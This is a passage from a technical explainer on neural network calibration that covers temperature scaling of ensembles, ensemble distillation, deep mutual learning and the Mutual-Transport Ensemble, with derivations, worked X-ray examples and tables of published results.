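This is zero only if all the members give the same probabilities. The more they differ, the less confident the average becomes. In the example with three networks, the ensemble's squared error is 0.122, but the error expected from its own probabilities is 0.198.

### Calibrating the average instead of the members

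The remedy is to average first and fit a temperature afterwards. In the example, a temperature of one third raises the ensemble's two confidences from 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.985 and 0.77, close to the accuracies in the table. Rahaman and Thiery tested the order of the two steps with ResNets on CIFAR-100.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
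| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Scaling each network before averaging gave the worst ECE. Averaging alone already made the ensemble underconfident on some images. Its average confidence was at most 80.6%, 2.2 points above its accuracy, so underconfidence must account for at least 1.8 points of its 5.9% ECE. A single temperature-scaled network has the best ECE, but it misclassifies 29 of every 100 images, compared with 22 for the ensemble.

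Mixup already tends to make networks underconfident, and averaging them makes this worse. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an average of four and 13.9% for an average of fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Fitting a temperature to the average of fifteen reduced the ECE to 3.2%. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) shows the same effect on artificial data, where an ensemble trained with mixup was confident only in a very small area around the training examples.

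How much correction an ensemble needs depends on how overconfident its members were. Wu and Gales tested several architectures on CIFAR-100. For one ensemble of DenseNets, averaging removed almost exactly the right amount of confidence, so fitting a temperature changed the ECE only from 1.58% to 1.56%. For an ensemble of wide ResNets, fitting a temperature lowered the ECE from 3.22% to 1.82%.

### Disagreement lowers the loss

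With cross-entropy, the ensemble's loss on an example is

$$-\ln \bar{s}_{\text{correct}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\ln s^{(m)}_{\text{correct}}}_{\text{average member loss}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{correct}}}{s^{(m)}_{\text{correct}}}}_{\text{diversity}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the averaged probability. In the example with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), suppose the first class is correct. The members' losses are 0.105 and 1.609, which average 0.857. The ensemble's loss is $-\ln 0.55 = 0.598$, so the diversity is 0.259. Diversity is never negative, because the logarithm curves downwards, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than the members' average loss. No such guarantee exists for the ECE.

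A change that improves every member can still harm the ensemble if it reduces diversity by more than it reduces the members' average loss. Temperature-scaling the CIFAR-100 networks lowered their average NLL by 0.10, from 1.17 to 1.07, but it lowered diversity by 0.18, from 0.39 to 0.21, so the ensemble's NLL rose by 0.08.

Developers nevertheless tend to tune one network and use its settings for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured how much this hurts ensembles of four or eight networks on four tasks, which were classifying photographs, graphs, tabular data and news articles. They compared settings chosen for single networks with settings chosen to minimize the ensemble's validation loss.

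- **Weight decay.** On three of the four tasks, the ensemble did best with less weight decay than a single network. The gains were small and uneven. On CIFAR-10 the ECE fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, close to the 0.45% or so that chance alone would give, and accuracy did not change. On the tabular data the error rate fell from 3.31% to 3.16%, but the ECE rose from 0.1% to 0.4%.
- **Temperature.** On CIFAR-10, giving each member its own temperature calibrated the members but made the ensemble's ECE worse than no scaling at all. One shared temperature, fitted to the ensemble's loss, improved calibration on three tasks but could worsen it on the graphs.
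- **Early stopping.** Stopping all members when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving gave a lower error rate and NLL than stopping each member at its own best point. Training lasted longer, which generally made the individual members' NLL and calibration worse. The ensemble's ECE improved on three tasks and held steady on the fourth.

Early stopping is the most practical of these, since it needs little extra computation if the members train in parallel. Ensembles stopped this way did not benefit significantly from temperature scaling afterwards. Choosing weight decay for the ensemble takes much more computation, because each candidate value requires training a whole ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt did not test very large models.

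### Why training the ensemble as one model fails

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared training an ensemble's members independently with training them together to minimise the ensemble's loss directly. Independent training gave higher accuracy for all eight architectures they tested on ImageNet.

| Members | Independent training | Joint training |
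| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| 3 DenseNet | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Jeffares and colleagues trace the failure to the diversity term. Joint training minimises the members' average loss minus their diversity, and members can increase their diversity without learning anything. Suppose two networks both correctly predict a value of 5. If one shifts its prediction to 8 and the other to 2, their average is still 5. Each member now has a squared error of 9, but the diversity is also 9, so the ensemble's loss stays at zero. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, though it requires no intent. The joint loss does not penalise opposite errors that cancel during training, but those errors may not cancel on new data.

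They looked for collusion in ensembles trained to predict numbers from four tabular datasets. The training loss was the average member loss minus $\beta$ times the diversity, so that $\beta = 0$ is independent training and $\beta = 1$ is joint training. Three results fit their explanation:

1. Diversity on test data stayed fairly low for most values of $\beta$ and then rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error.
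2. Each member's predictions contained a constant offset from the ensemble's. Subtracting these offsets leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but at $\beta = 1$ it typically removed about half of the diversity.
3. Near $\beta = 1$, removing a few members at random raised the error far more than it did at lower values, as one would expect if members were cancelling one another's errors.

The evidence for classifiers is less direct. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss, and test accuracy was lowest at $\beta = 1$. Both results are consistent with collusion, but neither isolates the cancelling errors as the regression tests do. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that partly joint training may still be worth trying, because the damage typically appeared only as $\beta$ approached 1. Values above 1 are useless, since the members can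 then lower the training loss without limit by moving their predictions further apart.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also optimised the ensemble's loss, but with better results. They used the loss to choose a few settings on validation data, which carries little risk of overfitting. Joint training, by contrast, uses it to fit all the members' weights to the training data.

### Whether more diversity helps

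Older kinds of ensemble benefit from members that differ more, even if each one becomes less accurate. A random forest, for example, averages decision trees that each see a random part of the data and its features. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether this is also true of neural networks by training nearly 600 ensembles with losses that encouraged or discouraged diversity to varying degrees. Encouraging diversity improved ensembles of small networks, such as an 8-layer ResNet, but harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as an 18-layer ResNet. Discouraging it in large networks was often harmless and sometimes helped. This is relevant to mutual learning because its training pulls the networks' predictions together.

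Abe and colleagues explain that most of a large network's predictions are already confident and correct, and that encouraging diversity during training harms these predictions most. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.010. Neither probability can rise much, so the members can differ substantially only if one probability falls. If one falls to 0.80, the ensemble's loss rises to 0.111, about eleven times as large.

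Developers can also get diversity without weakening the members, for example by combining different architectures. Abe and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 independently trained networks. Mixing architectures gave slightly better results than using a single one, but choosing stronger networks helped far more, even though they were often less diverse. Their lower diversity is partly due to how it was measured, as the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss. Diversity therefore can't exceed the average member loss, which falls as the members improve.

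Disagreement is still useful. Averaging Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 networks raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4%, which could not have happened if the networks had all given the same probabilities. Their disagreement came from independent training, without a term in the loss to encourage it. Abe and colleagues argue against making the individual networks less accurate in order to increase disagreement.

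### Distilling an ensemble

Knowledge distillation can reduce the computing resources needed to use an ensemble. It trains a student network to match the probabilities of a teacher network as well as the labels. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) uses students made of several subnetworks that share most of their weights, and trains each subnetwork to match one member of the ensemble.

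A student trained this way loses much of the ensemble's diversity. The ensemble's large networks classify nearly all the training images correctly and with high confidence, so their outputs on those images are almost identical. Their outputs differ on new images, but the student never trains on those outputs.

Nam and colleagues therefore alter each training image slightly before distillation. They pick one member at random, choose a random direction in its outputs, and calculate the small change to the pixels that would move its outputs that way. The same change usually moves the other members' outputs in different directions, which exposes their disagreement. Random noise of a similar kind did not have this effect. The next table gives their results for wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, all after temperature scaling.

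| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of four | 146 million | 82.52% | 0.661 | 2.2% |
| Student, no distillation | 37 million | 80.34% | 0.755 | 2.7% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 37 million | 80.51% | 0.744 | 2.1% |
| Student, altered images | 37 million | 81.88% | 0.674 | 2.6% |

The altered images closed about two thirds of the remaining gap in accuracy and more than four fifths of the gap in NLL, but they did not improve the ECE. With a much smaller student, the ECE fell from 13.6% to 2.7%, but that comparison may not include temperature scaling. The same ensemble has an ECE of 3.5% there instead of 2.2%, and a fitted temperature would normally remove most of a 13.6% error.

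The kind of disagreement matters here too. When Nam and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to make the teachers' predictions wrong, the student's accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 94.0% for ordinary distillation. Their method also does not reduce the computation needed for training, because the developer must train every member of the ensemble before training the student.

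## Deep mutual learning: how networks teach each other during training

Deep mutual learning takes one stage of training, whereas distilling an ensemble takes two. Two or more untrained networks start together, and each learns from the labels and from the others' current predictions. *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) proposed this as a way to get small, accurate networks without first training a large one. According to *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), researchers had already used statistical mechanics to analyse mutual learning among many students by 2009.

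### What a fixed teacher provides

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why a student can learn more from a teacher's probabilities than from the labels. A good network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, and far more rarely for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes include this difference, which is missing from the label "BMW".

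A well-trained teacher often gives the wrong classes such small probabilities that they hardly affect the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both networks by a temperature above 1 during distillation. This is the same operation as in temperature scaling, used here to enlarge the small probabilities so that the student can learn from them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one trained on the labels made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

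In another test, they removed every 3 from the distillation images. After they corrected the student's bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

### The losses and the training loop

Mutual learning replaces the fixed teacher with a peer that is still training. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the class probabilities that two networks give for the same image. Each network's loss is its cross-entropy plus a KL divergence that measures how far its prediction is from its peer's:

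$$L_1 = -\ln p_{1,\text{correct}} + \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1),$$

$$L_2 = -\ln p_{2,\text{correct}} + \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2).$$

The peer's prediction comes first in each divergence, so the loss penalizes a network for giving almost no probability to a class to which its peer gives much more. If the peer gives a class 0.1 and the network gives it 0.001, that class adds $0.1 \ln 100 = 0.46$ to the loss. In the opposite order, it would contribute only $-0.005$. Zhang and colleagues tried a symmetric divergence and found that it made no difference.

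Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give the two networks different random starting weights.
2. Draw a batch of training images and compute both networks' predictions.
3. Update network 1 to lower $L_1$, treating network 2's predictions as fixed.
4. Recompute network 1's predictions on the same batch.
5. Update network 2 to lower $L_2$, treating network 1's new predictions as fixed.
6. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

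The different starting weights matter. If two networks of the same design started with the same weights and updated simultaneously on the same batches, they would always make identical predictions (unless training had some other source of randomness). The KL term would then stay at zero, and each network would train as if it were alone.

With $K$ networks, each one compares its prediction with all the others and averages the divergences:

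$$L_k = -\ln p_{k,\text{correct}} + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \neq k} \mathrm{KL}(p_l \,\|\, p_k).$$

Dividing by $K-1$ stops the peers from outweighing the labels as the number of peers grows. After training, the developer can keep one network and discard the rest, so running it takes no more computation than running an ordinary network. The KL term needs no labels, so Zhang and colleagues also applied it to unlabelled images, which raised accuracy further when labels were scarce.

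*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) describes a very similar method, codistillation, developed mainly to use more machines in training. The networks share one architecture, and each learns to match the average prediction of the others. Zhang and colleagues use the peer term from the first batch, but Anil and colleagues add it only after an initial period of ordinary training, because matching untrained networks may do harm.

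### One training step

Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia. Network 1 assigns probabilities of 0.7 to pneumonia, 0.2 to healthy and 0.1 to tumour, while network 2 assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. As before, the cross-entropy gradient on each logit is the network's probability minus the label's. The KL gradient is the network's probability minus its peer's.

| | Pneumonia | Healthy | Tumour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
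| Gradient from the label, $p_1 - y$ | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient from the peer, $p_1 - p_2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient. The label alone would lower the tumour logit, but with the peer it rises, even though tumour is the wrong answer. The pneumonia logit still rises, but by less than it would without the peer.

Subtracting the gradient from the logits once changes network 1's probabilities to (0.77, 0.13, 0.10). (A real update changes the weights, and so the logits of other images too.) The tumour logit rises, but the pneumonia logit rises more, so the tumour probability stays almost the same. With the label alone, the probabilities would have become (0.79, 0.14, 0.08), and the tumour probability would have fallen by a quarter.

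Network 2 updates next. The updated network 1 gives tumour a probability of only 0.10, so network 2's tumour logit falls by 0.50, whereas the label alone would have lowered it by 0.30. Network 2's probabilities change from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0.79, 0.07, 0.14). Learning from its peer makes network 2 more certain than the label alone would, the opposite of the effect on network 1.

Another way to read the same step is as training towards a softer label. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that, at a temperature of 1, learning from a label and a teacher is equivalent to cross-entropy with a mixture of the two as the target. In mutual learning the mixture is half and half, so network 1's target is

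$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1, 0, 0) + (0.6, 0.1, 0.3)\bigr] = (0.8, 0.05, 0.15).$$

In mutual learning, the probabilities that the peer assigns to healthy and tumour vary between scans showing pneumonia and change as the peer learns, whereas label smoothing would give both classes the same probability on every such scan.

### The accuracy results

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. Their main tests paired networks of three kinds: a ResNet-32 with 0.5 million parameters, a MobileNet with 3.3 million and a wide ResNet with 36.5 million. The next table gives the CIFAR-100 accuracies from the conference version of the paper (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2018).

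| Pair | First network, alone | First, with peer | Second network, alone | Second, with peer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32 + ResNet-32 | 68.99% | 71.19% | 68.99% | 70.75% |
| Wide ResNet + ResNet-32 | 78.69% | 78.96% | 68.99% | 70.73% |
| MobileNet + ResNet-32 | 73.65% | 76.13% | 68.99% | 71.10% |
| MobileNet + MobileNet | 73.65% | 76.21% | 73.65% | 76.10% |
| Wide ResNet + MobileNet | 78.69% | 80.28% | 73.65% | 77.39% |
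| Wide ResNet + wide ResNet | 78.69% | 80.28% | 78.69% | 80.08% |

In the pair of ResNet-32s, one network gained 2.20 percentage points and the other 1.76. (The 2017 version misprints the 2.20 as 1.20.) Every network in the table improved. Every network in the same pairs also improved on CIFAR-10, by 0.21 to 0.85 points.

The gains on CIFAR-100 are not fully independent, because all of the comparisons use the same three baseline accuracies. If one baseline were low by chance, several gains would be inflated at once. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The wide ResNet's gain of 0.27 points when trained with a ResNet-32 could easily be chance, but gains of 2 points or more are harder to attribute to chance.

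A stronger peer did not always help more. ResNet-32 gained about 2 points when trained with another ResNet-32, but 1.74 with the wide ResNet, which has 73 times as many parameters. This suggests that peers do not help mainly by supplying better answers, since the wide ResNet should then have been the better partner. MobileNet, however, gained more from the wide ResNet (3.74 points) than from another MobileNet (about 2.5).

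The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.6% for MobileNet and from 62.7% to 63.5% for InceptionV1, an older convolutional network.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mutual learning on Market-1501, a set of 32,668 photographs of 1,501 pedestrians taken by six cameras. The task is to find other photographs of the same person, and the measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when correct matches are nearer the top of the ranking. Two MobileNets trained together reached an average mAP of 54.71%, compared with 50.15% for one trained alone. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, mutual learning raised the average mAP from 65.06% to 70.51%.

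These results seem sensitive to the setup. The 2017 version reported 46.07% for the MobileNet trained alone and 52.15% for the pair, so the baseline moved by about 4 points between versions, almost as much as the gain from mutual learning. Updating the two networks simultaneously on separate processors, instead of one after the other, raised the mAP from 54.71% to 58.46%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that peers help most when they are equally far along in training. But when the networks take turns, neither is more than one update ahead, and Anil and colleagues found little or no harm from using peers' predictions that were tens of thousands of updates old. A delay of one update therefore seems unlikely to lower the mAP by almost 4 points. Variation between training runs, or some other difference between the two setups, may explain more of the gap.

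### Comparisons with distillation, and later tests

Zhang and colleagues report that mutual learning beat distillation from a larger teacher. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 reached 69.48% accuracy with the wide ResNet as a fixed teacher and 70.73% when the two trained together. With MobileNet, the figures were 69.12% and 71.10%.

Distillation improved on training with labels alone by only 0.5 and 0.1 points in these tests, so it was a weak baseline. This may be partly due to the temperature. A fully trained wide ResNet gives nearly all its probability to the correct class on training images, so at a temperature of 1 its predictions add little to the labels. A peer that is still training makes softer predictions at the same temperature. Zhang and colleagues use no higher temperature in mutual learning, and if they also used none in distillation, their comparison understates how much a fixed teacher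 can help. Anil and colleagues expect codistillation to be only slightly better than well-tuned distillation.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) reran the original method as a baseline for their own variant in *Rényi Divergence Deep Mutual Learning*. All three of their architectures improved on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Alone | Two trained together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 69.60% | 72.34% and 72.49% |
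| ResNet-34 | 76.26% | 77.14% and 77.24% |
| VGG16 | 72.21% | 73.01% and 73.17% |

The German IT company inovex got less favourable results in *Deep Mutual Learning*, which compares the method with ordinary training and distillation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. In the first setup, the baseline exceeded 89% accuracy, but the best network trained by mutual learning averaged only 82.6%. Some networks dropped to the accuracy of random guessing partway through training and never recovered, and the others kept learning to match them.

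If such a peer gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, the other network's mixture target is 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for every other class. This is label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, far stronger than the usual 0.1. A network trained on this target could still be accurate, but it would be very underconfident.

Changing the optimiser and using a lower learning rate that rose and then fell stopped these failures. All the methods then reached between 87% and 89% accuracy, and mutual learning still did not beat the baseline. This result is weaker evidence than the favourable results of Huang and colleagues, because it comes from one easy dataset on which distillation also gained little. The experiment does show that an unstable peer can harm a network that would have trained well alone.

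### Wrong classes, entropy and flat minima

In Zhang and colleagues' explanation of these gains, the networks all soon predict the correct class for each training image, but they rank the next most likely classes differently because they started from different weights. Training them to match one another's predictions pools these estimates and spreads more probability over plausible wrong classes, which raises the entropy of the predictions. They argue that this leads training to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and that such networks do better on new images.

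Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, tested the value of the wrong-class probabilities in distillation from a fixed teacher on CIFAR-10. In one condition, they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the classes it did not predict. The total probability of those classes stayed the same, but the student could no longer learn from the teacher which classes resemble each other.

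| Student | Labels only | Shuffled teacher | Intact teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 convolutional layers | 86.86% | 87.73% | 88.48% |
| 6 convolutional layers | 85.18% | 86.30% | 86.55% |

The shuffled teacher gave 54% of the full gain for the larger student and 82% for the smaller one. These shares are imprecise because the accuracies had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points over five runs. Still, a good part of the benefit seems to come from softer targets of any kind, and some from information about which classes are similar. Peers may help for the same two reasons, although nobody shuffled predictions between peers in this experiment.

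Training with a peer instead of alone raised the average entropy of a ResNet-32's predictions on the CIFAR-100 training images from 0.26 to 1.71. For comparison, a prediction spread evenly over five classes has an entropy of 1.61.

Zhang and colleagues tested flatness by adding random noise to all the weights of two MobileNets, one trained alone and one with a peer. The two had about the same training loss before the noise was added, but the loss of the network trained alone then rose much more. They name CIFAR-100 as the dataset in the 2018 version of the paper, but Market-1501 in the 2017 version. The result fits the flatness explanation, but lower confidence could also produce it. As in the earlier two-class example, a smaller margin hardly changes the loss on right answers but greatly reduces the loss on wrong ones, so a less confident network could look flatter if the noise causes errors.

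"Deep Mutual Learning" also tests whether any method that raises entropy would work as well. On Market-1501, a MobileNet trained alone reached an mAP of 50.15% with ordinary training and 50.94% with what the paper calls entropy regularisation, compared with 54.71% with mutual learning. The paper concludes that learning which other classes a peer network considers plausible is more useful than a general preference for high entropy. But the method it cites for this comparison, Entropy-SGD, searches for wide valleys of the loss and does not directly penalise confident predictions. Such a penalty would have been a closer test.

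Another experiment supports the idea that peers must differ to be useful. When Zhang and colleagues added a loss that made the two MobileNets' internal features similar, mAP dropped from 54.71% to 51.01%, which removed most of the gain. Without that loss, the two networks learned visibly different features even though they matched each other's predictions.

*Representation Convergence* (2025) interprets mutual distillation as regularisation too, in reinforcement learning. For calibration, the important question is whether this regularisation actually limits confidence.

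### No lasting limit on confidence

The losses themselves set no limit. This follows from a short derivation that Zhang and colleagues do not give. Suppose both networks are flexible enough to choose their probabilities freely for every training image. If $y$ is the label written as probabilities, such as (1, 0, 0), the best prediction for each network is the midpoint between the label and its peer's prediction:

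$$p_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y + p_2), \qquad p_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y + p_1).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $p_1 - p_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_2)$, so $p_1 = p_2$. Substituting this back gives $p_1 = p_2 = y$. At the only joint optimum, therefore, both networks give the correct class a probability of 1, as they would with cross-entropy alone.

In the X-ray example, network 2 starts by giving pneumonia a probability of 0.6, so the best value for network 1 is 0.8. The best value for network 2 is then 0.9, followed by 0.95 for network 1, and so on. Each turn halves the remaining distance to 1. With a fixed teacher that always gave pneumonia 0.6, the process would stop after one turn, and the student's best value would stay at 0.8 however long it trained.

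The peer terms do not reduce the overall pressure towards confidence in a single step. If both networks update simultaneously, the peer terms add $p_1 - p_2$ to one network's gradient and $p_2 - p_1$ to the other's, so they cancel and the sum of the two gradients is the same as with labels alone. Once both networks assign the correct class a probability of 0.999, the peer terms are close to zero because the networks agree, and cross-entropy continues to raise the margin.

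Any softening must therefore come from how training proceeds and from the networks' limited ability to fit each image separately. Real networks use the same weights for all images, random cropping changes the images every epoch, weight decay penalises large weights, and training stops after a fixed number of epochs.

The entropy figures show that the softening can be large in practice. With 100 classes, the average entropy can be 1.71 (in natural logarithms) only if the average probability of the correct class is at most about 0.75. The ResNet-32's average cross-entropy on the training images must therefore have been at least $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29$, which is far from the joint optimum. Its probabilities cannot have fit the training data perfectly, although Zhang and colleagues write that their networks typically do.

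The same bound applies to the probability of the top class, so the network's average confidence on training images was also at most 0.75. Its test accuracy was about 71%, so if it was no more confident on test images, it was overconfident by at most about 4 points on average, and it may have been underconfident. For the network trained alone, the same calculation allows an average confidence of up to about 0.97, with a test accuracy of 69%. These confidence figures are only upper limits, and calibration itself was not measured until later work.

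Huang and colleagues tracked both parts of the loss during training. The cross-entropy kept falling, while the divergence between the networks stayed bounded but did not necessarily disappear. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradients of each network's loss shrink to within a constant of zero, and they suggest that any remaining movement in the weights might help networks leave narrow minima. The constant is only an upper bound, so the proof does not show that this movement occurs.

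Their test loss curves are more relevant to calibration. On CIFAR-100, the test cross-entropy of a network trained alone began to rise during training, the same sign of growing overconfidence that Guo and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues saw. Mutual learning limited this rise. Test loss also depends on accuracy and refinement, so we can't tell from the curves how much of the benefit came from better calibration.

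The mutual-learning loss does not limit confidence on its own. *Enhancing Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds an entropy term that keeps the joint optimum away from a probability of 1.

### Several peers and their average

With three or more networks, each network can either match every peer separately and average the KL terms, as in the formula for $K$ networks, or match the peers' average prediction, as in codistillation. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Market-1501, and matching the average gave worse results.

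The two methods should be the same. Write $\bar p$ for the average of the peers' predictions. Averaging the KL terms gives the gradient

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \neq k}(p_k - p_l) = p_k - \bar p,$$

which is also the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_k)$. For example, suppose a network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and its two peers output (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The separate gradients are (0.1, 0.1, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0), which average to (0, 0.1, −0.1). The peers' average prediction is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and subtracting it from the network's output gives the same result.

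The two losses differ only by an amount that depends on the peers, so the difference does not affect the network's update. inovex reaches the same conclusion by writing the KL divergence as cross-entropy minus entropy. With the same starting weights and batches, the two methods would train identical networks.

Zhang and colleagues say the difference they found arises because averaging concentrates the target on the correct class. They report an entropy of 0.28 with separate peers and 0.16 with the averaged peer. But the entropy of an average prediction can't be lower than the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the example, the peers' entropies are 0.90 and 0.64, which average 0.77, and the entropy of their average prediction is 0.80. The lower entropy of 0.16 must therefore come from differences between the networks in the two experiments. Chance could have caused these differences,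 or the code may have computed the average differently from the published formula.

Because only the peers' average affects the gradient, an additional peer can help only by improving that average or making it less noisy, and it changes little if the existing peers already agree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average mAP of a single MobileNet rose as the group grew from one network to five, and the networks' results became more alike. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) reports mixed results with more than two networks.

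## Treating the two networks differently: the Mutual-Transport Ensemble and Diff-DML

In deep mutual learning, both networks learn from the labels, so cross-entropy keeps pushing both towards full confidence. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Reliable Predictions with Mutual-Transport Ensemble*, trained a primary model and an auxiliary model, and removed the labels from the auxiliary's loss. The auxiliary learns only to match the primary's probabilities, while the primary learns from both the labels and the auxiliary. The developer discards the auxiliary after training, so despite its name the Mutual-Transport Ensemble (MTE) makes its predictions with a single network.

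### The two losses

Let $f$ be the primary's class probabilities for an image and $g$ the auxiliary's. The two losses are

$$L_f = -\ln f_{\text{correct}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f),$$

$$L_g = \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the auxiliary influences the primary. At $\alpha = 1$, the primary's loss is the same as in deep mutual learning. The auxiliary's loss differs only in lacking the term $-\ln g_{\text{correct}}$.

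In the earlier X-ray example, the scan shows pneumonia, the first network gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for pneumonia, healthy and tumour, and the second gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Suppose the first is the primary network, the second is the auxiliary, and both update at the same time. With $\alpha = 1$, the primary's update is the same as before, and the auxiliary's is much smaller.

| Second network's gradient | Pneumonia | Healthy | Tumour |
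| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep mutual learning | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| MTE | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Subtracting these gradients from the logits once changes the auxiliary's probabilities to (0.78, 0.08, 0.14) in deep mutual learning and (0.65, 0.11, 0.24) in MTE. The auxiliary is therefore less certain in MTE, and it gives the primary a softer target in the next step.

As in mutual learning, the primary's loss is equivalent to cross-entropy with a mixed target, now $(y + \alpha g)/(1 + \alpha)$, where $y$ is the label. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 1.2 on 5,000 validation images. The label makes up 71% of the target at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 45% at $\alpha = 1.2$. An untrained auxiliary gives every class about the same probability, so at the start of training this is label smoothing with $\varepsilon$ between 0.29 and 0.55, several times the usual 0.1. The smoothing becomes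 specific to each image as the auxiliary learns.

Calibration depends on $\alpha$. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was between 2% and 4% near both ends of the range and lower in between. A small $\alpha$ may leave the primary network overconfident and a large one may make it underconfident, which would explain this pattern. If so, tuning $\alpha$ on validation data would serve partly the same purpose as fitting a temperature, although $\alpha$ also changes what the network learns.

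With $N$ auxiliaries, the primary's loss averages the KL terms:

$$L_f = -\ln f_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(g_i \,\|\, f), \qquad L_{g_i} = \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g_i).$$

Only the auxiliaries' average prediction affects the primary's gradient, as with several peers in mutual learning. The auxiliaries don't learn from one another, and all of them follow the same primary, so a second one brings no information from the labels that the primary lacks. Each auxiliary adds computation during training but not when the primary is used. Liu and colleagues say one limitation of their method is that it needs an auxiliary about as capable as the primary, which is a problem for very large models.

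### The 2025 version

Liu and colleagues published the method again in 2025 as Differentiated Deep Mutual Learning, or Diff-DML. They describe two strategies for keeping the networks' predictions diverse: a Differentiated Training Strategy and a Diversity-Preserving Learning Objective.

Diff-DML appears to be MTE under a new name. The supplement to the 2025 paper contains the same proposition and proof as the preprint, and its scores for Diff-DML on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet are identical to the preprint's scores for MTE. The "learning objective" is probably the auxiliary's loss without labels, and the "training strategy" may be the separate learning rates described below, though both matches are inferences.

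### Proposition 1 and the link to ensembles

Liu and colleagues connect their method to deep ensembles with a short proposition. Let $h$ be a weighted average of the two networks' predictions,

$$h = (1-\beta)f + \beta g,$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. They treat $h$ as a fixed target during each update, even though it contains the primary's own prediction. The proposition states that

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, f) = \beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f),$$

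where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the primary's weights. In other words, pulling the primary towards the two-network average changes its weights in the same direction as pulling it towards the auxiliary.

This is easy to check on the logits, where the KL gradient is the prediction minus the target. With $h$ as the target it is

$$f - h = f - (1-\beta)f - \beta g = \beta(f - g).$$

For the X-ray and $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the average is (0.65, 0.15, 0.20). The gradient towards it is (0.05, 0.05, −0.10), which is half the gradient towards the auxiliary, (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). The proof by Liu and colleagues works with the weights directly. The part of $h$ that comes from the primary drops out because the primary's probabilities always sum to 1.

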